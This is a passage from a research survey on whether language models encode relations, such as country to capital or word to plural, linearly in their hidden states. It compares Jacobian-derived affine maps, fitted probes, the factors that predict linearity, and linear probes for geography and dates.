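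The wording of the question made little difference, with four phrasings of the capitals question scoring between 84% and 87%. A more serious worry is that the subject's state could already be tailored to the relation, because seven examples come before the subject in the prompt. To check this, the researchers applied the finished maps to states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, and the results were similar. So a map can recover "trumpet" from the state at "Davis" even when the prompt doesn't mention instruments.

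Relations that did well in GPT-J also tended to do well in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. Rohweder and colleagues ran the method on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, in 2026 and again found that results varied between relations.

Faithfulness and causality were strongly correlated across relations, at 0.84, when Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank of the inverse to give the best causality. When they chose them for the best faithfulness, the correlation was 0.74. They also picked $\beta$ to make the two measures agree as well as possible, and with $\beta = 1$ the correlation would have been 0.58. It is therefore safer to read 0.84 as the best agreement available than as independent confirmation.

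One reason the two tests disagree is that an edit changes only one vector, after one layer. By then, later tokens may already have picked up information about the original subject from earlier layers, and the edit can't remove it. The later the edit, the more of this information they have picked up, so causality can fall while faithfulness is still high.

Faithfulness eventually falls too. For athletes and their sports, it stayed high from layer 7 to layer 17 and then dropped sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the state at the end of "LeBron James" both holds information about James and is used to predict the next token. In prompts full of sentences like "Roger Federer plays the sport of tennis", the next token after a name is "plays", and late layers may discard James's attributes to predict it. The researchers tested this with prompts containing only pairs such as "Roger Federer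 tennis". There, the token after the name is the sport itself, and faithfulness kept rising in the later layers.

### Is the matrix necessary?

An affine map has so many adjustable values that it's worth checking whether something simpler would do. Hernandez and colleagues compared four alternatives:

- Identity: apply the unembedding directly to $s$.
- Translation: add one vector to $s$, the average of $o - s$ over the examples.
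- Regression: fit a linear map from $s$ to $o$ on the same eight examples.
- Early input: use the same Jacobian method, but start from the subject's token embedding and not from a middle layer.

The affine map was the most faithful in every category of relation, and pure translation did much worse. Applying an affine map to token embeddings also gave poor results, which suggests that the map needs information the early layers add about the subject.

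The translation result doesn't show whether relations are offsets in the sense of king − queen = man − woman, because that equation compares vectors from the same space, whereas $s$ and $o$ come from different layers. A translation lacks the matrix that could correct for this mismatch.

The regression comparison is not a fair test of linear maps in general. With eight examples and 4,096 dimensions, a standard regression can output only combinations of the eight output states it was fitted on. If those belong to eight capitals, it has little chance of predicting a ninth. The Jacobian method also uses eight examples, but each one provides a whole matrix of derivatives. Its better performance shows that derivatives are an efficient source of information, but it doesn't show how well a linear map could do with hundreds of examples.

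*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested the affine map with and without $b$, again in GPT-J but on a different dataset, with fifty word pairs per relation. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the full map reached 95% faithfulness and the matrix alone reached 90%. It turned "child" into "children" and "teach" into "teacher", so it did more than add a standard ending. On the remaining relations, which concern meanings and facts, the full map reached 61% and the matrix alone 40%.

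Translation, which adds only $b$, failed on word forms but did well on many of the relations where the matrix alone was weak. In a test on Llama-7b in several languages, the matrix alone gave the right colour for 19% of objects, translation gave 45%, and the full map gave 70%. Part of the gain from $b$ may be a push towards common answers, since a few colours cover most objects. Even so, translation does much worse on average across relations, but not on every relation.

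Xia and Kalita also found that the best $\beta$ for their data was 7, about three times the value Hernandez and colleagues used for the same model. The constant evidently depends on the dataset as well as the model.

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) gets a linear map out of a network in a different way from the averaged Jacobian. It freezes the non-linear parts of the network for a given sentence, much as Golden did, and averages the resulting linear operators over three examples per relation. On Pythia-1B, a small open model, this matched the model's top answer more often than the Jacobian method did for most of the relations tested. But the *TensorLens* operator takes in every token of the sentence, while the Jacobian method uses only the subject's state, so some of the gain may come from the extra input.

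### The attribute lens

A relation's map can be applied to any hidden state, including states from sentences that have nothing to do with the relation. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. It computes $D(\text{LRE}(h))$ for a state $h$ and lists the top tokens. They applied it to the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", about an American senator who had played professional basketball and studied at Princeton. The sports map and the university map each extracted a different attribute from the same states.

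The more demanding test used prompts designed to make GPT-J give a wrong answer. Some stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then started the same sentence a third time. Others stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 of each, all about facts that GPT-J completed correctly without the distraction.

| Prompt | Correct object ranked first | Correct object in top three |
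|---|---|---|
| Repetition, model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repetition, attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction, model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction, attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

In more than half of these cases, the map still decodes the state at the last mention of "England" as "London", even though the model outputs "Oslo". The lens reads the subject's state, and the copying happens elsewhere. This evidence doesn't justify treating the lens as a general lie detector, because it needs a separate map for each relation, it works only for relations that have a good map, and the researchers knew in advance which fact to look for.

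### Training a probe on the model's own probabilities

The Jacobian method derives a map from the model's computation, but a map can also be fitted to data. A good fitted map shows that the answer is linearly available in the hidden state. A good Jacobian map also shows that the model's computation from that state to the answer is close to linear. A relation can have a good fitted map without a good Jacobian map if the information lies along a simple direction but the later layers extract it in a complicated way.

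Valer and colleagues fitted linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For a sentence $x$ and a question about it, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ when it sees both, rescaled so that the allowed answers sum to one. The probe sees only the hidden state $h(x)$ for the sentence without the question, and predicts

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h(x) + c_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot h(x) + c_{y'})}$$

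Training adjusts the weights $w_y$ and constants $c_y$ to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical:

$$d_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y p(y \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x_i)}{q(y \mid x_i)}$$

Measuring the divergence is stricter than comparing top answers. Suppose the model gives "past" a probability of 98%, with 1% each for "present" and "future", and the probe gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The top answers agree, but the divergence is 0.42.

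The four questions were which of 20 languages a sentence is in, what tense it has, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. These are properties of whole sentences, so the results are only indirect evidence about relations like "capital of". For example, given the input "The capital city of Laos is Vienna", the probe has to predict whether the model would call the sentence false, not which city is the capital.

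The table shows how well each method predicted the model's top answer from a middle layer, measured by the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. For the "shuffled" column, Valer and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on hidden states randomly reassigned to the wrong sentences.

| Model and question | Shuffled | Jacobian map | KL probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
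| Llama, tense | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Llama, fact or opinion | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Llama, truth | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Gemma, language | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Gemma, fact or opinion | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, truth | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The KL probe clearly finds linear structure that the Jacobian map misses, most obviously for tense. But the setup favours the probe. It was trained on about 6,500 to 8,000 sentences per question, while the Jacobian map used five. The two methods also needed different prompts, and with its own prompt the Jacobian map sometimes defaulted to particular answers, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" for Gemma. Valer and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ only up to 5, and 5 was the best value in four of the eight cases, so a larger one might have worked better, as it did for Xia and Kalita.

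On fact or opinion, Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities to every sentence, and the real probe did no better than the shuffled one. This shows why the shuffled column is needed. On the same question, Llama's answers were slightly worse than always choosing the more common label, yet the probe predicted them well, so a relation can be linear in the model and still be wrong about the world.

The best layer depended on the question. In Llama, probes for language and tense worked well in early layers, while those for opinion and truth peaked in the middle. Rephrasing the question had a modest effect. Llama's results for truth barely changed when the allowed answers were "valid" and "invalid" or "yes" and "no" instead of "true" and "false", but Gemma's varied noticeably, especially in early layers. Asking in Italian which language a sentence was in lowered the scores for both models.

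### Predicting the answer's output vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, returned to facts about entities, in order to test a theory that a subject's vector can hold all its attributes at once. Their probe is an affine map from the subject's state to $g(o)$, the unembedding vector of the true answer's first token. For Miles Davis, the target would be the vector for "trumpet" itself, not the final state from which GPT-J predicts it. Training minimizes

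$$1 - \cos\big(Ws + b,\; g(o)\big)$$

The cosine compares only the directions of vectors. When the researchers tried squared distance instead, the predicted vectors shrank towards zero, similar to the collapse that Paccanaro and Hinton had to prevent in 2000.

They used 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations among them. They had Claude compile the facts and told it to skip any entity it wasn't certain about. For each relation, they trained the probe on 80% of the subjects and tested whether it ranked the right token first, out of the whole vocabulary, for the other 20%. At the best layer, it did so for 58–66% of cases about people and 33–46% of cases about films, depending on which of the five models they probed. The best layer was usually in the second half of the network.

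Facts compiled by a language model might be unusually easy for other language models, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a knowledge graph. They kept only facts for which the right token was among the model's top three predictions. In three models, the probes got 53–55% right, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy again varied by relation, with about 85% for languages spoken but only about a third for places of birth.

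Ravfogel and colleagues found a stronger linear encoding of output vectors than was reported in 2023, and they attribute the difference to their larger dataset and cosine objective. That is plausible, given how little data the earlier regression had. Their finding doesn't overturn the result on company CEOs, because their company data includes founders and headquarters but no CEOs. It also doesn't contradict the claim that GPT-J decodes CEOs non-linearly, since a fitted probe tests only what is available in the state. In these pretrained models, they measured correlations and made no edits.

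### Target, data and controls

The three methods differ in almost every respect that could affect the verdict.

| | Jacobian map | KL probe | Output-vector probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | final hidden state | probabilities of 2–20 answers | unembedding vector of the answer |
| Examples per relation | 8 | about 6,500–8,000 | about 260–1,330 |
| Correct means | the model's top token | the model's probabilities | the true answer |

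The last row is easy to overlook, partly because "faithfulness" can refer to different targets. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the accuracy of the predicted object token, without reference to the model's own output. The correct object and the model's output are the same for Hernandez and colleagues, who kept only facts that the model completed correctly, but they can differ in the main experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues. If a model has never learned where an architect was born, a probe scored against the truth will fail for reasons unrelated to linearity.

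Even with more data, a more flexible probe could easily memorize the subjects it trains on. For Llama-3.1-8B, each output-vector probe has about 4.2 million weights but at most 1,330 training subjects. Hernandez and colleagues give this as a reason to derive the map from the model instead of training one. The usual safeguard is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. The same kind of probe is trained on the same hidden states, but with randomly assigned answers. If it does well on those too, it has enough capacity to learn arbitrary pairings, and a high score on the real answers is little evidence about what the hidden states encode.

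Testing on new subjects prevents simple memorization from raising the score. Valer and colleagues' shuffled probes can still learn which answers are common, so they add a check against lopsided answers. Neither safeguard rules out a probe that guesses from the name. Someone called Giovanni probably speaks Italian, and a probe can learn this from the name's tokens even if the model has no information about the person.

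Comparing layers helps show how much the model adds to what the token embeddings already provide. Ravfogel and colleagues score each prediction as one divided by the rank of the right token, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5, and then average the scores. For people, the average was 0.44 on the token embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, so the layers in between add a good deal that the embeddings don't provide. For programming languages, the average rose only from 0.45 to 0.55. That smaller gain is harder to interpret, because a name like "Python" can be a single token, and its embedding could itself store facts about the language.

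## Why are some relations linear and others not?

In GPT-J, affine maps worked for almost all comparatives but for hardly any company CEOs. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. Researchers have linked these differences to what the map extracts, how prominent the answer already is in the subject's state, how often the subject and object appear together in the training text, and the type of relation. Most of the evidence is correlational, and the number of possible answers complicates nearly all of it.

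### Using one relation's map on another relation's subjects

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) built a map for each relation and applied it to the subjects of every other relation. They started with the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues, mainly in GPT-J, and then used a set of 79 relations that overlap more in meaning. Their scores measure accuracy against the true object.

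Many maps failed when applied to other relations, but the successes formed blocks. The maps from landmarks to countries and from languages to countries belonged to one block, and the maps for antonyms of adjectives and of nouns belonged to another. Accuracy was zero between blocks with nothing in common. The successes suggest that each map doesn't capture just one specific relation, since such a map should fail on all the others.

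The three most interchangeable maps were those for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. Each map had an accuracy of around 0.65 on all three kinds of subject, and the occupation map was more accurate on characteristics than the map for characteristics was. But there are only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one scores at least 0.5, which makes 0.65 weak evidence for a shared gender map.

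Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as an associated country, rather than specific relations. Some of their results fit this conclusion less well. They expected all the gender relations to form one block, but those about roles and those about people's names formed separate blocks. The age relations had nothing in common. The map for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective, a similarity that has little to do with meaning.

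A stricter test needs two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Turkey and Brazil, and built one map for capitals and one for largest cities. They then swapped the two maps' matrices but left the constants in place. They did the same for 24 athletes, with maps for their sport and playing position. The table shows how many answers were correct.

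| Relation | Own matrix | Swapped matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country → largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete → position (24) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete → sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for capitals gave no correct capitals on its own, but it still gave 12 when combined with the matrix for largest cities. Even with a matrix computed from a sentence about currencies, 6 of those 12 remained correct. Plausibly, the largest-cities matrix raises the scores of cities associated with the country, such as Ankara and Istanbul for Turkey, and the constant raises the scores of capital names relative to other city names.

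The samples are small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose $\beta = 3$ after looking at an earlier version of the experiment that included some of the same subjects. But the result held when they estimated the constants from 500 random sets of other subjects. This is consistent with the idea that the matrix extracts something general, and suggests that much of what is specific to a relation is in $b$.

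### Fitting 47 maps into under a million numbers

If maps share most of their content, it should be possible to store them together in much less space. In GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, which assembles each relation's matrix from shared parts:

$$W_r = Q\Big(\sum_k c_k(r)\,T_k\Big)P$$

$P$ shrinks the subject's state from 4,096 numbers to, say, 100, and $Q$ expands the result back to 4,096. The $T_k$ are a few small matrices. All relations share $P$, $Q$ and the $T_k$, and differ only in the weights $c_k(r)$, which are a linear function of the language model's embedding of the relation. With a reduced size of 100 and eight matrices $T_k$, there are 931,968 parameters in total, including those used to compute the weights.

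Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more accurate than the separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41. That comparison favours the networks, because they were trained on the true answers, while each Jacobian map used eight examples. A better test is accuracy on held-out subjects, where the compressed maps averaged 0.42 across the 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving the relation's most common answer. They beat that baseline on 49 relations, tied on 8 and lost on 22.

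Even maps for relations with unrelated meanings have some structure in common, so overlap in meaning can't account for all of the compression. The original 47 relations overlap little, yet the shared network still did better for its size than separate low-rank matrices did.

Christ and colleagues also used the network to generate maps for relations it hadn't seen in training. It beat the most common answer on 15 of 20 such relations, and the Jacobian map on 12. But it succeeded only where the training set contained a relation so similar that its map would have worked unchanged, so the network was in effect selecting the right existing property.

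By contrast, with 50 arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", the network reached an average accuracy of 0.96 on relations left out of training. These relations lie close together and have a natural order, so a linear function has a good chance of interpolating the missing ones. No similar order places "company CEO" between two other relations.

### How prominent the answer is in the subject's state

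The general matrices might succeed when subject enrichment has already made the answer prominent in the subject's state. Rohweder and colleagues tested this idea with a readout they call the entity lens. It adapts the Jacobian lens to entities of one type, such as countries or people, and doesn't use the relation.

To read the state for Russia, they put the name into a neutral sentence, "Russia is known for". They then take Jacobians, from the subject's state after layer 17 to the final state, at other countries $s_i$, and compute

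$$\text{lens}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

Subtracting $s_i$ is meant to remove what Russia has in common with countries like Spain and Italy. Applying the unembedding to the result ranks the whole vocabulary, and "vodka" and "Kremlin" should then rank above "Europe".

For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues look up where the lens ranks the model's actual answer for each subject, and use the median as the relation's score. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. The table shows examples, with the lens scores converted back into approximate ranks.

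| Relation | Faithfulness | Subjects per answer | Median rank of the answer in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete → sport | 95% | 63.6 | 17 |
| Country → largest city | 92% | 1.0 | 6 |
| Landmark → continent | 92% | 189.4 | 270 |
| Country → capital | 88% | 1.0 | 7 |
| Person → university | 59% | 1.3 | 24,000 |
| Star → constellation | 47% | 11.7 | 3,200 |
| Person → father | 7% | 1.0 | 5,100 |
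| Company → CEO | 5% | 1.0 | 32,000 |

Several controls left the correlation intact. It was 0.757 after accounting for the number of subjects per answer and 0.784 after also accounting for how readily the model produces the answer token in generic text. Leaving out all relations about any one type of subject, such as people, gave values between 0.696 and 0.799.

Rohweder and colleagues also checked prominence without the lens. They let the model write freely after prompts such as "Here are some facts about" followed by the subject, and counted how often the true object came up. A city's country appeared 96% of the time, and a person's father 11%. Across the 14 relations with published rates, the rank correlation between rate and faithfulness is about 0.70. Capitals are an exception, with a rate of only 29% but one of the better maps.

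The correlation of 0.7355 is less reliable than its precision suggests. Rohweder and colleagues chose each map's layer and $\beta$ from 36 combinations using the same subjects they then scored it on. The smallest relations have only 19 to 24 subjects, so this choice can raise their scores noticeably. Two relations about presidents also needed a correction, because the tokenizer put a separate space token before each year and the map and the model both predicted that space every time. The correction was clearly right, but without it the correlation would have been 0.416.

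OLMo-3-7B also gave the best result of the seven models tested. In the other six, the same lens reached between 0.43 and 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, applying the unembedding to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. For Qwen3 8B, the correlation varied from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt, and adding a line break before the original prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66. The finding that prominent answers go with faithful maps looks fairly robust, but the strength of the relationship varies with the model and the prompt.

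The subtraction can also remove the attribute being looked for. When Rohweder and colleagues read the states of French speakers against eight other French speakers, the median rank of "French" worsened from 47 to 665. A version without the subtraction kept "French" at rank 55, and its correlation with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B was slightly higher, at 0.765.

So far, prominence explains differences between relations much better than differences between individual facts. Within a single relation, the lens's ranking of an answer and the map's ranking of it had a median correlation of only 0.235. Part of the reason is that the model may interpret a name as referring to something else. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens produced "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit a rabbi named Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it produced terms related to computer-controlled machining, often abbreviated CNC.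 Better data might raise the correlation.

### Few possible answers and many

A map can also be faithful while using very little information about the subject. In the dataset, 74% of the landmarks assigned to a continent are in Antarctica, so a map that always returned "Antarctica" would do well. This is probably why the landmark-to-continent relation has a faithfulness of 92% even though the typical answer ranks around 270th in the entity lens.

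The university relation has a similar problem caused by tokens. OLMo-3-7B's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that returned "University" for everyone would match the model 59% of the time, the same score as the fitted map.

Fathers, mothers and CEOs are at the other extreme, with hundreds of possible answers and a different one for almost every subject. All three maps did much worse than the lens predicted. In general, the more subjects shared each answer, the better a map did relative to the lens. Capitals also differ from country to country, but the dataset has only 24 of them. The results for parents are harder to interpret because Rohweder and colleagues scored maps on all subjects, including people whose parents the model may not know. If the model guesses a name, that name may not be stored in the subject's state.

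Common answers don't fully explain why affine maps can predict a model's answers. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps by regression for 28 relations in four models. On held-out subjects for which the model answered correctly, the maps were 33 to 37 percentage points more faithful than a constant answer.

For their main measure, Lu and colleagues compared the map's output $\hat{o}$ with $o$, the average hidden state over the text of the true answer:

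$$\Delta\cos = \text{mean}\big[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\big]$$

The second term is the value with the subject's state left unchanged. By this measure, company CEOs scored 0.62, fathers 0.69 and the countries of landmarks 0.94. So CEOs and fathers rank near the bottom whether the map comes from regression or Jacobians. But constellations scored 0.92, even though their Jacobian map is only 47% faithful in OLMo-3-7B. The cosine is probably high whenever the map's output is close to the names of constellations in general, even if the closest name is the wrong one.

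The same tendency may affect how models answer questions about unfamiliar subjects. Lu and colleagues invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and tested four models on them. A model might answer "United States" when asked for the country of "Tedoso Hall", although the right response was "I don't know". The models gave made-up answers more often for relations with high linearity scores, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation makes it easy to produce an answer of the right type for any subject. But a country is also easier to guess than a CEO, whether or not the relation is linear, and their controls don't fully separate the two explanations.

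A relation can be linear even if it has many possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers on random facts, in which each relation paired 4,096 subjects with 4,096 different objects. When the vectors had at least 128 dimensions, the models learned every fact, and one linear map per relation recovered the right object for held-out subjects almost perfectly. Training in the largest setting could show each fact up to about 230 times, which is more often than ordinary text mentions who most people's fathers are.

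### How often the subject and object appear together

Frequency in the training text could explain why some answers become prominent. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text for 10,488 subjects and objects, and counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. They also built Jacobian maps for 25 factual relations. They judged the maps mainly by causality, because a model early in training may give the same answer to everything, which makes a map look faithful.

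The average number of co-occurrences, on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The frequency of the subject alone gave 0.66 and that of the object alone 0.59. Merullo and colleagues also found how often subjects and objects had to appear together, on average over a relation, before mean causality exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
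| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Some relations below these thresholds also have good maps, so the thresholds aren't strict requirements. But they suggest that the smaller OLMo model needs more repetition than the larger one.

Merullo and colleagues measured OLMo at several stages of training to test whether good maps depend on repetition in the training data or on the model's general ability. Relations whose subjects and objects had already appeared together often enough had good maps after only 41 billion tokens, early in training, which favours repetition. The link between repetition and linearity is also strong enough that a regression trained on measurements of linearity in one model could estimate, within a rough range, how often terms had appeared in another model's training data.

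But models also learn frequent facts best, and the accuracy of the model's answers correlated strongly with causality too. A model can learn a relation well without making it very linear, however. It named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality for that relation was only 44%. For common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation with frequency was much weaker, at 0.42, perhaps because texts rarely state both halves of such a fact. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity.

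Rohweder and colleagues found weaker links when they counted documents in OLMo-3-7B's training data. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with how often the subject and object appeared together, and 0.57 with how often the object appeared at all. Document counts are cruder because a long document can mention two names far apart. Faithfulness is also more sensitive than causality to common answers, which could explain why the frequency of the object matters more here. Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but they differ on which count matters most.

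Comparing subjects within one relation avoids some of the confounding between relations. Of the 22 countries in the experiment with swapped matrices, 9 came from the original dataset, and Rohweder and colleagues added 13 that are rarer in text. The unmodified map for capitals got 7 of the original 9 right, but only 5 of the 13 rarer ones, where it sometimes returned the country's own name, as with Kazakhstan, or a famous city linked to the country, such as Paris for Morocco. The model itself got all 22 capitals right. These results are consistent with frequency affecting how prominently a state encodes a fact, even after the model has learned it, but 22 countries are too few to be conclusive.

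*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that next-token training tends to make patterns linearly accessible when they are both common in the data and useful for prediction.

### Word forms, word meanings and facts

In most comparisons, linear approximations work better for relations between word forms than for facts. In Xia and Kalita's tests on word forms, the matrix alone nearly matched the full affine map, and this held beyond English and GPT-J. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% in Llama-7b and the full map scored 68%.

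Some of that success is easier to achieve than it looks, because a derived word often begins with the original word, so a map can match the model's first token by returning its input. Xia and Kalita counted how often the matrix produced the full derived form. It did so in all 42 cases for plurals, but for nouns ending in "-ness" it produced the full form 7 times and only the stem 35 times. Returning "conscious" for "consciousness" is weak evidence that the matrix has learned to form nouns, even though it may match the model's first token.

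Prefixes have the opposite problem. Fifty words starting with "un-" have only seven different first tokens. A constant can supply a first token like "un" without information about the subject, and the full map did outperform the matrix alone by more on prefixes than on other word forms. Xia and Kalita suggest that shared first tokens make a relation less suitable for a linear map, but a matrix can send many subjects to the same point, as with the cities in France.

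Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, seem to find an even sharper divide. They extended the dataset that Xia and Kalita used, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), to 100 or more word pairs for each of its 40 relations. They took word vectors from GloVe and from the final layers of two neural models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. For each relation, they looked for matrices $L$ and $R$ such that

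$$L e_1 + R e_2 = 0$$

for related words with vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$, while for every unrelated pair the left-hand side has a length of at least 1. The error is the average squared length that remains for related pairs.

| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivation, such as nouns in "-ness" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic facts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
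| Word meaning, such as part and whole | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The zeros probably result from having few pairs relative to the size of the vectors. In GloVe, the two vectors in a pair contain 600 numbers in total, while a relation in the derivation group has about 125 related pairs on average. With so many more numbers than pairs, suitable matrices will almost always exist for a one-to-one relation, even if every word has a random vector. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues tested neither random vectors nor pairs left out of the fit, so we can't tell from the zeros whether the models organize word forms linearly.

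The larger errors also follow partly from the definition. Consider languages spoken in a country. India is related to both Hindi and English, and the United Kingdom to English. If all three pairs satisfy the equation, then

$$L\,e_{\text{UK}} = -R\,e_{\text{English}} = L\,e_{\text{India}} = -R\,e_{\text{Hindi}}$$

The equation therefore also holds for the United Kingdom and Hindi, which should count as unrelated. No choice of word vectors avoids this, so relations with many such overlaps must have an error above zero. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues do find that many-to-many relations are the hardest. The part-whole relation had an error above 1 in all three models, while antonyms, which overlap less, stayed around 0.33. But these errors mostly reflect the pattern of links in the data. Xia and Kalita still provide better evidence for a difference between word forms and facts, because they tested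 their maps on new words.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the same process. When a subject and an object often occur together in the training data, the layers plausibly write the object prominently into the subject's state. A fairly general matrix can then carry the prominent attributes forward, and the constant favours answers of the right type. This crude procedure is enough when there are only a few possible answers. With hundreds of candidates, the state must distinguish each answer from many similar ones, and small errors are more likely to change the top token.

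On this account, the type of relation matters mostly because it affects the other factors. Word forms are common, and their answers often share a token with the subject. Capitals are often mentioned with their countries. Most CEOs and fathers are rarely mentioned, and their names are hard to guess.

Rohweder and colleagues go further and suggest that linearity is largely a property of the subject's representation and not of the relation. This can't be literally true, because in OLMo-3-7B the map from countries to their capitals was 88% faithful, while the map from the same countries to their currencies was only 40% faithful. The entity lens isn't given the relation, but its score depends on where it ranks that relation's answers. Linearity therefore depends on how prominently a subject's state encodes one particular answer, which differs between relations even for the same subject.

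It's less clear whether frequency affects linearity only by making answers prominent. Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the number of answers and how readily the model produces them, but not for how often subjects and objects appear together. One could test this directly by training models on the same facts with different amounts of repetition, then measuring prominence and linearity in each model. If two facts had equally prominent answers but the one repeated more often still had the better linear map, prominence couldn't fully explain the effect of frequency.

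## Do hidden states mirror places, dates, cycles and hierarchies?

A good affine map for "located in" shows that a model's hidden state for Lyon carries information about France, but not whether the states for many cities are arranged geographically, with Lyon between Paris and Marseille. Researchers have looked for such arrangements among places, dates, weekdays and months, and in hierarchies such as city, country and continent. A linear projection of the hidden states usually reveals the expected arrangement. It is harder to establish that the model uses it, or that positions between the known points mean anything.

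### Reading coordinates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models. They gave the models 39,585 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", took the hidden state at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in two smaller areas and for three kinds of date. The table shows R² for Llama-2-70B on names not used to fit the probes, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

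| Predicted property | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Location, United States | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Location, New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Publication date of headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The non-linear probe, a small neural network, barely improved on the linear one. Asking the model for the location before giving the name also made little difference, which fits the idea that subject enrichment happens regardless of the question.

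But a probe could score well without any map in the model. If each hidden state contained only a marker for the country, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training data and place every city at the centre of its country. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a city's true location than it put the city itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a real map, because markers for regions larger than a country could produce the same result.

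Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reanalysed the release dates and US locations in Llama 2-7b to see what a linear probe can read besides the coordinates. Let $\phi(z)$ be the part of the hidden state that depends on the release date $z$. As $z$ runs from 1950 to 2020, $\phi(z)$ traces a curve, and a probe with weights $w$ reads the function $w \cdot \phi(z)$. If $\phi(z)$ moved along a straight line at constant speed, every probe would read the date itself, up to scale and shift. A curve that bends through several dimensions allows other probes to read other functions of the date, such as whether a song came out in the 1970s.

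Modell's method searches for all the functions of a date or place that a linear probe can predict well from the hidden states. It found several for dates and many more for places, and some were easier to predict than the dates or coordinates themselves. The decades were roughly linearly separable, and so were many US states. The hidden states therefore contain regional information that could make a coordinate probe's results misleading. They could still contain a map as well, because linear probes can recover both regions and coordinates if the hidden states lie on a sufficiently curved sheet. Because the method fits smooth functions, the smoothness of the resulting curves and sheets is partly an assumption.

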